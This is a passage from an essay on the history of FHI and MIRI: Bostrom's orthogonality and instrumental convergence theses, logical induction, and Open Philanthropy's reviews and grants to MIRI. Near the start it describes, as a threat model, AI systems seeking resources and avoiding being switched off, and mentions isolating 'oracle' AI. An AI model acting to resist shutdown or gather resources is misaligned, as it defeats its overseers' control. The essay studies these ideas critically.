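The orthogonality thesis, which is close to the view Yudkowsky had reached in 2002, holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Alone, it shows only that a superintelligence with bad goals is possible. The instrumental convergence thesis gives a reason to expect trouble, because it holds that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same things along the way, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. A machine with the goal of proving theorems and a machine with the goal of making paperclips would both benefit from more computers,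 and both would do worse if somebody switched them off. If this is right, even a harmless-sounding goal could bring a sufficiently powerful system into conflict with people.

Bostrom published on both claims in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2012. He, Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong also published a paper there on "oracle" AI, a system that its makers keep isolated and use only to answer questions. By then FHI had hired Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers.

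FHI also shared an early version of the manuscript with readers outside the institute at its January 2011 conference, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind was a speaker. It held further meetings in 2012 and 2013, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell gave the main address at the last one. *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, five years after Bostrom had started work on a different book.

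FHI's way of working let Bostrom change the project's subject and gave him nearby colleagues from several disciplines to criticise each version. As far as Sandberg's account shows, no funder was waiting for the book Bostrom had originally planned. The Martin School's second grant was for studying future technologies and their social effects, which easily covered the new book.

However, Bostrom was the director. FHI usually hired people on contracts shorter than five years, so a junior researcher whose chapter grew well beyond its planned length would have had to win an extension before finishing. The book is good evidence of what the institute did for its founder, but weaker evidence of what it did for everyone else. FHI's general book on existential risk did not appear until 2020, when Ord published *The Precipice*.

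### Agent foundations

MIRI was smaller than FHI, and its research was much narrower. In the autumn of 2016 it had seven technical researchers and a budget of about $1.75 million for the year, up from $950,000 in 2014. Nearly 90% of its 2015 income came from donations and the rest from grants, so it could spend most of its money on whatever its leaders thought mattered, provided that enough donors agreed.

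The researchers chose a programme called agent foundations, which was about how an ideal reasoner should handle logic, probability, decisions and reasoning about itself. Existing mathematical theories of ideal reasoning left out some facts about any real machine. For example, AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised, is a model of a perfect learner that would do well in almost any environment, but no computer could run it. It also treats the agent as separate from the world it is learning about.

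A real AI would be a program running on a computer inside the world it acts on. It would have too little time to work out everything that follows from what it knows. If it knew its own code, it would be odd for it to ask "what would happen if I did this?" about an action that the code rules out. If it could improve itself, it would also have to judge whether to trust a later, smarter version. MIRI wanted a theory that covered such cases, and in 2015 it set itself the very ambitious target of developing a "fully naturalized AIXI" by 2020, meaning a theory as general as AIXI for an agent that is part of its own environment.

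In its 2016 appeal to donors, MIRI explained why theoretical research might make AI safer. It thought that only a small fraction of the many possible designs for a machine smarter than people could be aligned with human aims, and that developers were unlikely to find one of them unless they understood how their systems reasoned. MIRI was pessimistic about getting this understanding from the machine learning of the time, in which engineers trained a system on data without a detailed theory of how it would reach its answers. It hoped that better theory would inspire different AI techniques.

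You could accept everything MIRI said about the small target and still doubt the plan. For it to work, the theory had to come in time, and the developers of the first very capable systems had to build on it. If they used machine learning instead, even a good theory of ideal agents might explain little about the machine they had built. MIRI knew that others, including its funder Open Philanthropy, disagreed with it on this.

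### Logical induction

The programme's most prominent result came in September 2016 with *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which is about what probability a reasoner should give to a mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

This differs from ordinary uncertainty. Suppose a computer is about to print a number. If the number depends on a coin toss you did not see, no amount of thinking will tell you what it will be. But if you know exactly what the program does, say that it works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, you are unsure only because you have not done the calculation, and more thinking would settle it.

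Standard probability theory works for the coin but not for the digit. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If φ is true, it follows logically from the rest of mathematics, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. In probability theory, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. A perfectly consistent reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything. I. J. Good, who later wrote about the ultraintelligent machine, had recognised the problem by 1950.

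Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a stock market in which each mathematical sentence has its own shares. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 50%. The set-up has these parts:

- Dₙ is the list of sentences that a slow process of proof has established by day n. It only ever gets longer.
- Pₙ(φ) is the price of a share in φ on day n, somewhere between 0 and 1.
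- A trader is a program that looks at the prices so far and decides what to buy and sell on day n.
- A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵. A running time of 2ⁿ would be too long.

On each day, a trader's holdings, including cash, have a value under each assignment of truth and falsehood that is still consistent with Dₙ. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed floor but have no ceiling, which means it risks a limited amount and can make an unlimited profit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

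#### A toy case

Suppose that shares in sentences of the form "the nth digit of pi is a 7" keep selling at $0.05, although about one such sentence in ten is true. A trader buys one share each time. Nine times out of ten it loses its 5 cents, and one time in ten it makes 95 cents, so its average gain per share is

0.1 × 0.95 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.05 dollars.

At a price of 0.05, a hundred shares cost $5 and pay out about $10. The trader can keep buying them forever and make unlimited profit, so a market that meets the criterion cannot keep the price there. If the price stuck at 0.20, the trader would sell shares instead and gain about 10 cents on each. The price therefore has to settle near 0.10. Most people would have given the same answer, but here it follows from a general rule about not losing money to simple strategies.

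If the trader bought a new share every day without waiting for the old ones to pay out, its unsettled bets would pile up. As far as anyone had proved, they could all fail, so its possible losses would grow without limit. The trader should therefore cap the number of bets it has open and wait for the proof process to settle some before it buys more. It loses nothing by waiting, because the market never closes.

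The digits must also be hard to predict. A computer can find the nth digit of pi in polynomial time, so an efficient trader could calculate it, and the market price would then have to reflect the actual digit. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by using digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so quickly that traders soon can't calculate the digits in time. They prove that the price tends to 0.10 if no strategy of the permitted kind can find a subsequence where sevens are more or less common than one in ten. Mathematicians believe that pi's digits are patternless in roughly this way, but nobody has proved it.

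#### Why such a market can exist

It is not obvious that any set of prices could satisfy the criterion, because traders' orders can depend on the prices themselves. For example, suppose χ is the sentence "the price of χ is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and its shares are worth $1, so a trader should buy, but at 50 cents or more χ is false and the trader should sell. A trader who switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would therefore want to trade at every price.

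Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by requiring a trader's orders to change continuously as prices change. A trader that buys χ at one price and sells it at another must then do neither at some price in between. To build their market, they list the efficient traders, combine them into one giant trader that takes in more of them each day, and set each day's prices so that the giant trader has nothing to gain from trading. They prove that a computer program can do this for any process of proof.

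The paper lists 17 properties that earlier writers wanted a good reasoner to have. The algorithm was designed to have only two of them, to be computable and hard to exploit, and the paper proves that it has ten more as a result. For instance, the price of each sentence eventually settles, because otherwise a trader could keep buying when it was low and selling when it was high.

A logical inductor can also become confident in a statement before it is proved. "Logical Induction" compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often produced formulas without proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before verifying it. Similarly, if an efficient program generates a stream of true theorems, the market learns to price each new theorem near $1, even if finding its proof takes vastly longer than generating it. A logical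 inductor also learns to trust its future prices more than its present ones, which is relevant to MIRI's question about machines that revise themselves.

"Logical Induction" openly acknowledges its algorithm's weaknesses, calling it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing time, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that may be. It cannot choose which questions are worth thinking about. It also makes no decisions, so it is at most one component of the agent that MIRI wanted to understand.

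The result did attract outside interest. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it a "major 130-page paper" in his blog post *Stuff That's Happened*, though he was not a neutral reader, since an earlier essay of his had helped to inspire it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues presented a short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), at an academic conference on rationality and knowledge. Mathematicians can still find uses for the idea. *Math for AI safety* (2026) applies it to programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One simple example, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will. A logical inductor could instead estimate the probability that the other will cooperate, and improve the estimate while the search for a proof continues.

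### What could a department have done?

A university department could have produced nearly all of the work on enhancement, which had public funding and journals willing to publish it. The same is true of a study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, which an economics department would presumably have welcomed. The study came from a Martin School programme that began in 2011, and it led to the widely quoted claim that automation might threaten 47% of jobs.

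Logical induction is a harder case, because philosophers and computer scientists had been publishing on the problem for more than 60 years. I. J. Good took an early interest in it. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the standard of rational betting for reasoners with limited powers, and in 2012 three computer scientists used a betting market to design a learning algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues credit all of this work, and a university group could have taken the next step.

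This is slightly at odds with MIRI's 2016 policy of avoiding problems that academic and industry researchers were well placed to address. MIRI could fairly reply that academics had been well placed for decades and had not found this answer. MIRI added a reason to care about the problem now, and several people with the time to work on it together. A lecturer could have had the idea, but might have struggled to justify writing a 130-page paper about an algorithm that nobody would run.

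*Superintelligence* depended less on its institution than its history suggests. A philosophy professor with a permanent post could have spent five years writing it, but would have had more trouble finding a study group that took the premise seriously or money to hire two technical researchers. Without that institution, the book might still have appeared, though probably later and with a weaker treatment of the technical questions.

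The whole brain emulation roadmap would have been harder to place. It was too speculative for most neuroscientists and not philosophical enough for philosophers, and FHI published it as its own technical report. Agent foundations had a similar problem as a continuing programme. A department might have supported work on one good theorem, but it probably would not have paid a team for years to develop a theory of machines that did not exist, with publication as a secondary aim.

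When someone asked about MIRI's academic publications under its 2016 appeal, a staff member replied that the advantage of working outside universities was that MIRI could ignore the pressure to "publish or perish", and that if it recreated that pressure it might as well move to a university. He thought logical induction happened to be useful both for MIRI's research and for attracting academic collaborators, while a line of work called "Optimal Predictors" was useful only for the research. A university department would have had little reason to fund that second kind of work, and a donor asked to fund it could find very few people to give a second opinion.

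## How did funders judge research that few people could assess?

MIRI's donors largely had to judge its agent foundations research themselves. They had few outside experts to consult, whereas a funder reviewing a chemist's grant application can ask other chemists whether the work is any good.

Holden Karnofsky was the donor who judged such research most publicly. He heard about the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. In a 2010 post, GiveWell said it would keep learning about AI risk and might change its mind in either direction. Karnofsky became more negative about the institute, then more positive, and as head of Open Philanthropy he gave it millions of dollars.

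### Karnofsky's case against the institute

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend the charity. He posted the essay on LessWrong, the online forum where most of the institute's supporters would see it.

Karnofsky began by supposing that the institute had built a superintelligence and given it a goal that seemed safe, and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of disaster at over 90% if anyone switched the machine on. The programmers might have chosen the wrong goal or expressed the right one incorrectly. The machine might also have a mistaken picture of the world that nobody noticed in time. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where experts still find errors in security proofs after decades of practice. Karnofsky thought that complex plans usually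 fail when people cannot test and adjust them, and this plan offered no chance to do so.

He also asked why the machine needed a goal at all. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky called such a program a "tool" and contrasted it with an "agent":

- Both kinds of program start by calculating, from a fixed set of data D, which action A would maximise some quantity P.
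- A tool then shows the user A, with the reasons for it.
- An agent carries out A.

If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action out. A very capable tool might even help people design a safe agent, which would make the institute's earlier theory obsolete. Karnofsky was bothered that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent and had published almost nothing to justify that assumption.

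His other main objection was that the institute's case depended on the future going one particular way. Less general AI systems might transform the world first, and a theory from 2012 might then no longer apply. He compared some of the work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between "friendly" and "unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. Overall, he expected the institute's research to have no effect, but thought that any effect it did have would be to increase the risk.

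Karnofsky had kept out of these arguments for years because he thought others were better qualified, so he also judged the institute by things an outsider could see. No one with obvious expertise had clearly endorsed its arguments, and its two most famous supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, did not seem to agree with them. The staff appeared to believe they were unusually rational, but had few achievements to support that belief. In 2009 the institute had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

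Karnofsky suggested that the institute could prove itself by winning better endorsements or by inventing something that would sell. A successful product would show a donor that capable people ran the institute, but not that their theory of friendly AI was correct. It may still be the best evidence available to a donor who can't follow the research, though relying on it rewards a rather different skill from doing that research.

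Some supporters told Karnofsky that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He rejected this argument and pointed out that Yudkowsky did too. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund for future use. He also promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply.

### The institute's reply

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, read a draft of Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He thought its complaints were either correct, especially about past management, or mistaken in ways that the institute had never explained clearly in writing. In the comments, he recalled phoning the institute's advisers when he took over. Most told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky also commented that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation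 and had known it.

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky conceded much less about tools. In longer replies, they argued that a tool could hide many of the same dangers, so designing a safe one would take the same kind of expert. Muehlhauser added that people would have strong incentives to turn tools into agents. A system administrator in the comments said he did this routinely. He would write a program to answer a question and, once it was reliable, let it act with as little human input as possible. Another commenter argued that a person who follows a plan too complicated to understand provides little safeguard.

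Both sides could follow this argument without advanced mathematics. Karnofsky had assessed the institute's assumptions and management but barely discussed its technical research, and there was very little of it at the time.

### What the missing endorsements meant

Four years later, Karnofsky published *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (Open Philanthropy, 2016). The most important change was in how he interpreted the lack of expert support.

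In 2012 he had assumed that any really important topic would have a community of experts. If those experts did not endorse the institute, he thought, they presumably had strong arguments against it that they had not bothered to publish. His best guess was that the arguments had something to do with tools and agents.

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet people who worked in AI. Their colleagues mostly had no interest in AI risk, or worried about looking unserious, and did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing it. Karnofsky skimmed *Superintelligence* before publication and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools.

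He also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which engineers train a system by rewarding it for good results. That method might make it easier to build an agent than a tool, and very hard to see how either one reached its answers. This made his 2012 picture of a program that explains its reasoning to the user look optimistic.

Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. He decided to give less weight to missing endorsements and more to arguments that effective altruists took seriously. He also became less insistent on being able to test and adjust a plan, since Bell Labs and Xerox PARC, two corporate laboratories, had produced great value through long-term bets with little outside accountability.

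I think this is mostly right about silence, since people who haven't looked at an argument provide no evidence against it.

The 2009 AAAI panel, however, had examined the claim that AI was dangerous and was sceptical. Even if AI researchers had no good answer to that claim, it would not follow that MIRI's mathematics could make AI safer. Open Philanthropy treated whether it could as a separate question.

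Karnofsky considered whether his views had changed because his friends had, and decided this was a minor factor. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had come to Open Philanthropy from FHI. Beckstead led the foundation's investigation of MIRI, working mainly with Daniel Dewey, one of FHI's first technical AI safety researchers. A funder who wanted staff with years of experience in the subject could hardly avoid hiring from the institutes or their circle. Such people understood the work better than outsiders would, but they were also more likely to think the field worthwhile.

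### The 2016 review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to find out whether solving the problems in agent foundations would make AI safer, and how much progress MIRI had made on them.

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what an extra researcher would contribute. It was also wary of older work, because one of its advisers, Paul Christiano, might have collaborated on it.

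| Result | Subject | Who assessed it | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Theorem-proving software that reasons about its own proofs | Two advisers, one outside reviewer | Technically impressive, according to the outside reviewer |
| "Optimal Predictors" (draft) | Logical uncertainty | Two advisers, two outside reviewers | Very mixed |
| "Inductive Coherence" | Logical uncertainty | Two advisers, two outside reviewers | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
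| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Logical uncertainty | Two advisers, two outside reviewers | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| Logical induction (not yet written up) | Logical uncertainty | Dewey and Christiano, after a presentation in person | No outside review |

The four advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The table lists only seven outside reviews for these eight people, and Open Philanthropy does not explain the difference. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and talked to its staff many times. At the end, the advisers met Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky for a full day to compare impressions.

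The advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial to making AI safe. Some thought solving them would help but would be hard. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

Open Philanthropy summed up the reviewers' opinion of most of the work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers thought a supervised student would do substantially better.

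The comparison looks bad for an institute that spent $1.65 million in 2015, though it covered only the five results, which MIRI had picked under rules that excluded some of its other work. It may also undervalue the work of formulating problems, which MIRI's researchers had to do themselves, whereas a doctoral student in an established field can usually get a well-defined problem from a supervisor. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early and in detail, but counted this separately from the papers.

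In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) quoted the reviewers at length and often agreed with them. One outside reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" called MIRI's researchers smart but without "real computer science sensibilities", while admitting to having read several of their papers without much care. Another was "not extremely impressed" and thought the paper's significance was largely subjective. Soares shared that view and did not find "Inductive Coherence" or "Asymptotic Convergence" especially compelling on their own.

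He found it interesting that the two papers did not fit together. "Inductive Coherence" gave a way to assign probabilities that respected logic, so that the probabilities of two claims known to exclude each other could not add up to more than 100%. "Asymptotic Convergence" gave a way to learn from patterns, such as the frequency of each digit in pi. A good reasoner should do both, but the simple methods for each seemed incompatible. MIRI's attempts to combine them led to logical induction. The reviewers had assessed the two papers separately, before anyone had published that result.

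Soares thought the deeper disagreement was about MIRI's reasons for doing theory, namely how much developers need to understand an AI's reasoning and whether basic research can change which kind of AI comes first. Someone who disagreed with him on both could agree that every theorem was correct and still see little reason to fund the work.

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000. It thought its assessment might be wrong, and noticed that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic. It also wanted more people and a wider range of approaches in the field. Part of the money was meant to thank MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. Karnofsky and his colleagues admitted that they could have defended any figure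 from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose one that they felt would signal their attitude accurately.

### If reviewers would be unimpressed either way

MIRI had predicted the result, telling Open Philanthropy that the reviewers probably would not be impressed, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress, unless they had far more discussion with MIRI than they had time for. Soares gave "Asymptotic Convergence" only an 8% chance of striking outside reviewers as good in its own right, and "Inductive Coherence" a 20% chance.

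If MIRI was right, the review was a poor test. The value of a bad review depends on how much more often bad work gets one than good work does:

odds of progress after the review = odds before × (chance of a bad review if there was progress ÷ chance of a bad review if there was none)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a donor thinks it 50% likely that MIRI has made substantial progress. If reviewers dismiss bad work 95% of the time and good work 20% of the time, a dismissal should lower the donor's estimate to about 17%. If they instead dismiss good work 80% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 46%. If they dismiss good and bad work equally often, the estimate should not change.

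The forecast came true, but this does not count in MIRI's favour. A group that knew its work was weak could have made the same forecast, and so could any crank who expects experts not to understand him. The forecast shows that MIRI did not invent the excuse afterwards, but not that the excuse was correct.

If MIRI's explanation is right, people who spend much longer on the work should come to value it more, and a funder can check whether they do. Christiano's relative optimism fits this, but he had worked with MIRI before, so he may have spent the time because he already liked the ideas. Dewey spent about 100 hours, and the foundation remained unconvinced of the work's value despite what it called "a great deal of effort" to understand it. These two cases conflict, and two are too few to settle the matter.

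The response to "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" suggests that Open Philanthropy's reviewers could recognise at least some kinds of quality. HOL is a system of logic that many theorem-proving programs use, and the paper had already appeared at a conference on such programs. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. So MIRI could impress an academic whose field had standards that applied to the paper. But Open Philanthropy had trouble finding even that one suitable reviewer, and the other papers did not belong so clearly to any field.

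The forecast was also about whether reviewers would be impressed, so it is a weaker answer to the complaint that the research was irrelevant. An adviser could understand all of the mathematics and still reject agent foundations because deep learning seemed likely to arrive first.

Open Philanthropy knew about the forecast and said it saw no compelling alternative to the review, other than the long conversations it was already having. It could have waited to see whether other researchers took up the results, but MIRI would have had to find money elsewhere in the meantime.

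### One enthusiastic reviewer

In 2016 Open Philanthropy planned to reassess MIRI more fully after two years, and said it would probably stop supporting MIRI within two or three years unless the case for funding it became stronger. In October 2017, before the two years were up, it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years.

The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. According to the foundation, the reviewer was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and had impressed at least one of its close advisers. The foundation had never found anyone else with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's research. It also worried less about appearing to endorse MIRI, because it had made several other grants in the field.

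Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical on balance, and the foundation claimed only that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable. This looks a little like the argument Karnofsky had rejected in 2012, that a tiny chance of success is enough when the stakes are high, but it requires a larger chance. By 2016 he had come to think that staff at MIRI and FHI generally argued that the scenarios that mattered to them had probabilities of at least 1% or 10%. Open Philanthropy did not publish its estimate of MIRI's chance, so readers cannot tell how far above "tiny" it was.

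If MIRI was right about reviewers, one favourable review can reasonably outweigh several lukewarm ones. In the invented example, reviewers dismiss good work 80% of the time and bad work 95% of the time, so they are four times as likely to praise good work as bad. A single favourable review should then raise a donor's confidence that the work is good from 50% to 80%. But this assumes that the donor asked only one person. If ten people gave independent opinions, and the donor knew only that at least one was favourable, the figure should be about 69%, because even bad work would have a 40% chance of at least one favourable review. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had asked about logical induction.

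MIRI could not rely on this reviewer alone. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that the institute had to raise the other half of its budget from other supporters. The foundation usually avoids providing more than half of an organisation's money, so that the organisation does not become too dependent on it. MIRI's other donors therefore had real influence over its funding, though few of them were probably better able than Open Philanthropy to judge the mathematics.

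### The dispute over peer review

Dunja, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the grant was more than seven times the size of the previous one but came with a much shorter explanation. It was more than double a starting grant from the European Research Council, which she put at about €1.5 million. Yet the case for it depended on one anonymous expert's opinion of a paper that no peer-reviewed journal had published. She could find no journal article by MIRI since 2015, and no paper at a prestigious AI conference.

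She wrote to both organisations and says MIRI never answered. Open Philanthropy replied that its assessment rested largely on the expert's reasoning, and that it did not have permission to share that reasoning or the expert's name. This is hard to reconcile with its public statement that it would not generally make such a grant based on one review alone. Both statements could be true if the foundation was already close to a decision and the review settled it, but outsiders cannot check this.

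Her account of MIRI's publications is too harsh. Garrabrant and colleagues had presented a short version of "Logical Induction" at an academic conference in 2017, and MIRI researchers had a paper on game theory at a leading AI conference in 2016. Anonymity is also common, since journals rarely name their referees. But in 2016 Open Philanthropy had published anonymous reviews of three papers, so readers could judge the arguments for themselves, whereas in 2017 they had to trust its description of a person they could not identify.

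Dunja's more serious complaint was that there had been no open call in which research groups competed for the money and a panel of experts chose between them. The Future of Life Institute had run something close to this in 2015, when it invited proposals and Open Philanthropy helped to fund the winners. For MIRI, Open Philanthropy instead decided how much to give one applicant it already knew.

### Larger grants and shorter explanations

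After 2017, Open Philanthropy had a committee that dealt with support for effective altruism decide the size of MIRI's grants. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) lists a grant of $2,652,500 over two years, including money added in November 2019. The addition probably explains why other figures circulate. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) announced a further $7,703,750.

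| Year | General support for MIRI | What the foundation said about its decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Detailed review, with strong reservations about the research |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | One very positive review of logical induction, and less worry about signalling |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | The committee's combined judgement |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | The committee's combined judgement |

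These four grants add up to about $14.6 million, more than half of which came in 2020. For both later grants, the foundation said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and referred readers to its earlier explanations. The announcements describe no new technical assessment. Combining several people's judgements can cancel out individual mistakes, but it helps less if they all rely on the same earlier reviews.

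All four grants were for general support, so MIRI did not have to spend them on the kind of work the reviewers had read. Eight months after the 2020 grant, Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed. A funder that bets on small chances of great success should expect most of its bets to fail, so this failure does not show that the grants were a mistake. For the same reason, it is difficult to say what result would have shown that the foundation had judged badly.

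### What a university panel would have done

A research council usually sends a proposal to several specialists. A panel then ranks the proposals and funds them from the top until the money runs out. Most such panels would have rejected MIRI in 2016, because work judged "nontrivial but unimpressive" rarely ranks high enough to be funded. They would also have asked Christiano to stand aside because he was a former collaborator, losing the adviser who had thought about the subject longest.

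Open Philanthropy gave MIRI far more attention than a panel could, since no panel member could spend 100 hours on one applicant. The foundation also published its doubts, after letting MIRI's staff read the text, whereas academic applicants normally get such criticism in private. And it could give a partial grant to a project it thought was probably not worth funding in full. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, but a panel would struggle to defend it.

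The panel's advantage is that its members have to say why one proposal deserves the money more than another, so an applicant cannot succeed just because a funder has grown used to supporting it. This works best when the referees share standards, and in 2016 only the paper on HOL had a clear set of standards. A panel that followed its referees would probably have backed that work. Soares reported in September 2016 that the follow-up project, which the Future of Life Institute supported, was "slow going" because HOL itself needed more development. "Logical Induction" came out that same month, from the line of research behind the two papers that had not impressed reviewers.

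## What did isolation do to the research?

Scientists depend on outsiders to find their mistakes. A rival repeats an experiment and gets a different answer, or someone tries to use a result and finds that it doesn't work. Researchers are isolated, as the term is used here, when they lose this correction. Isolation is different from a poor reputation, since people who think badly of a group may still catch its errors, while a famous group may hear only praise.

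Researchers can be isolated in three ways. They can work so far from the engineers who build AI systems that neither group has much reason to test the other's ideas. They can keep their results secret. They can also get plenty of comments, but only from people who share their donors, online forums and assumptions. MIRI is the best case to study because it was isolated in each of these ways at some point and usually published its reasons for changing course.

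### From machine learning to an alternative

In August 2016 MIRI planned to continue its work on agent foundations while starting a second research programme, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", on how to align powerful systems that resembled the machine learning of the time. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), Soares scored progress in each area from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), based on the largest result. The figures in brackets are the earlier predictions.

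| Area | Subject | 2015 | 2016 | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalised induction | Reasoning about unproved claims, and learning about a world that contains the learner | 5 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 |
| Decision theory | How an agent should choose | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | Trusting a successor smarter than oneself | 3 (3) | 4 (1) | 1 |
| Error tolerance | Staying safe when the designers have made mistakes | 1 (3) | 1 (3) | 1 |
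| Value specification | Giving a system the right aims | 1 (1) | 2 (3) | 1 |

MIRI classed most of its machine learning agenda under error tolerance and value specification, the areas with the lowest scores. The agenda was new, and MIRI had few people to work on it. Its two latest recruits in autumn 2016 were both going to work mainly on agent foundations. MIRI also assigned the scores itself. Even so, they are evidence against the simple view that MIRI would have progressed faster by moving closer to machine learning.

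MIRI had a joint research project with DeepMind at this time and was on good terms with OpenAI, but its contacts were narrowing. After AI researchers published their own agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in 2016, MIRI spent less time on outreach to the AI community at large and more on people it already knew at the leading companies. It also planned more internal retreats and fewer events like its 2015 summer workshops.

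MIRI's staff had meanwhile become more worried about how soon human-level AI might arrive. Successes such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, led them to put a moderately higher probability on its arriving before 2035, and to give more weight to scenarios in which it had a lot in common with existing machine learning. MIRI hired software engineers to help it look for an alternative to existing systems, although its staff's new views might have been a reason to study those systems more closely.

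Engineers usually train a neural network by gradient descent. They measure the network's error, adjust its millions of internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. The resulting network may work very well even though nobody designed its reasoning or can follow it. Nate Soares argued in *2018 Update* (2018) that even if researchers made such systems much more robust, an advanced AI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align. MIRI therefore wanted new foundations for optimisation that would be as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. Its staff wrote software, much of it in Haskell, to test their intuitions about how this might work.

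Soares called the aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. His example was infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 could not have explained what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, but a student today can, because Georg Cantor and others worked out better concepts. Soares expected the alignment problem to look easier once somebody could name it precisely.

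Outsiders would have found this kind of progress very difficult to check. A machine learning researcher who claims a better method can show that it makes fewer errors on a standard test. Soares admitted that, for the moment, people would have to recognise deconfusion mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. MIRI therefore needed unusually good critics for this research, but it was about to stop showing the work to most of them.

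### Private by default

In April 2017 MIRI said it would keep its exploratory research private until at least late that year. By November 2018 its policy was to keep most results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

One reason was that an insight into safe AI might also help someone build dangerous AI sooner. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, so that a programmer knows how large the rounding error could be. It makes calculations more reliable without making them faster, so a discovery like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't sort photographs of cats by itself, but it was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can. Soares did not know which of the two MIRI's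 results would resemble, and thought it could take a long time to find out.

He also thought that secrecy helped people think. Some MIRI researchers were holding back from new ideas until they had considered whether the ideas might be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely on closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. This is plausible, but the evidence is the researchers' own reports, and people can feel more productive when their output hasn't increased.

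The rest of Soares's case was about time. He thought that explaining half-formed ideas to a wide audience would slow the research and do the audience little good. People already looked at MIRI's staff "kind of funny" when the staff got excited about logical induction, and readers often misunderstood the purpose of MIRI's papers. Soares was putting little effort into papers himself. He said that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually," on his solution to the original version of one problem from MIRI's 2014 agenda.

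MIRI had also worked out what the policy would cost:

- It would have more trouble attracting and evaluating new researchers.
- Outside researchers would lose the chance to build on its insights.
- MIRI would get less feedback from visitors and from scholars elsewhere.
- Donors would see less of the work and find it harder to judge.
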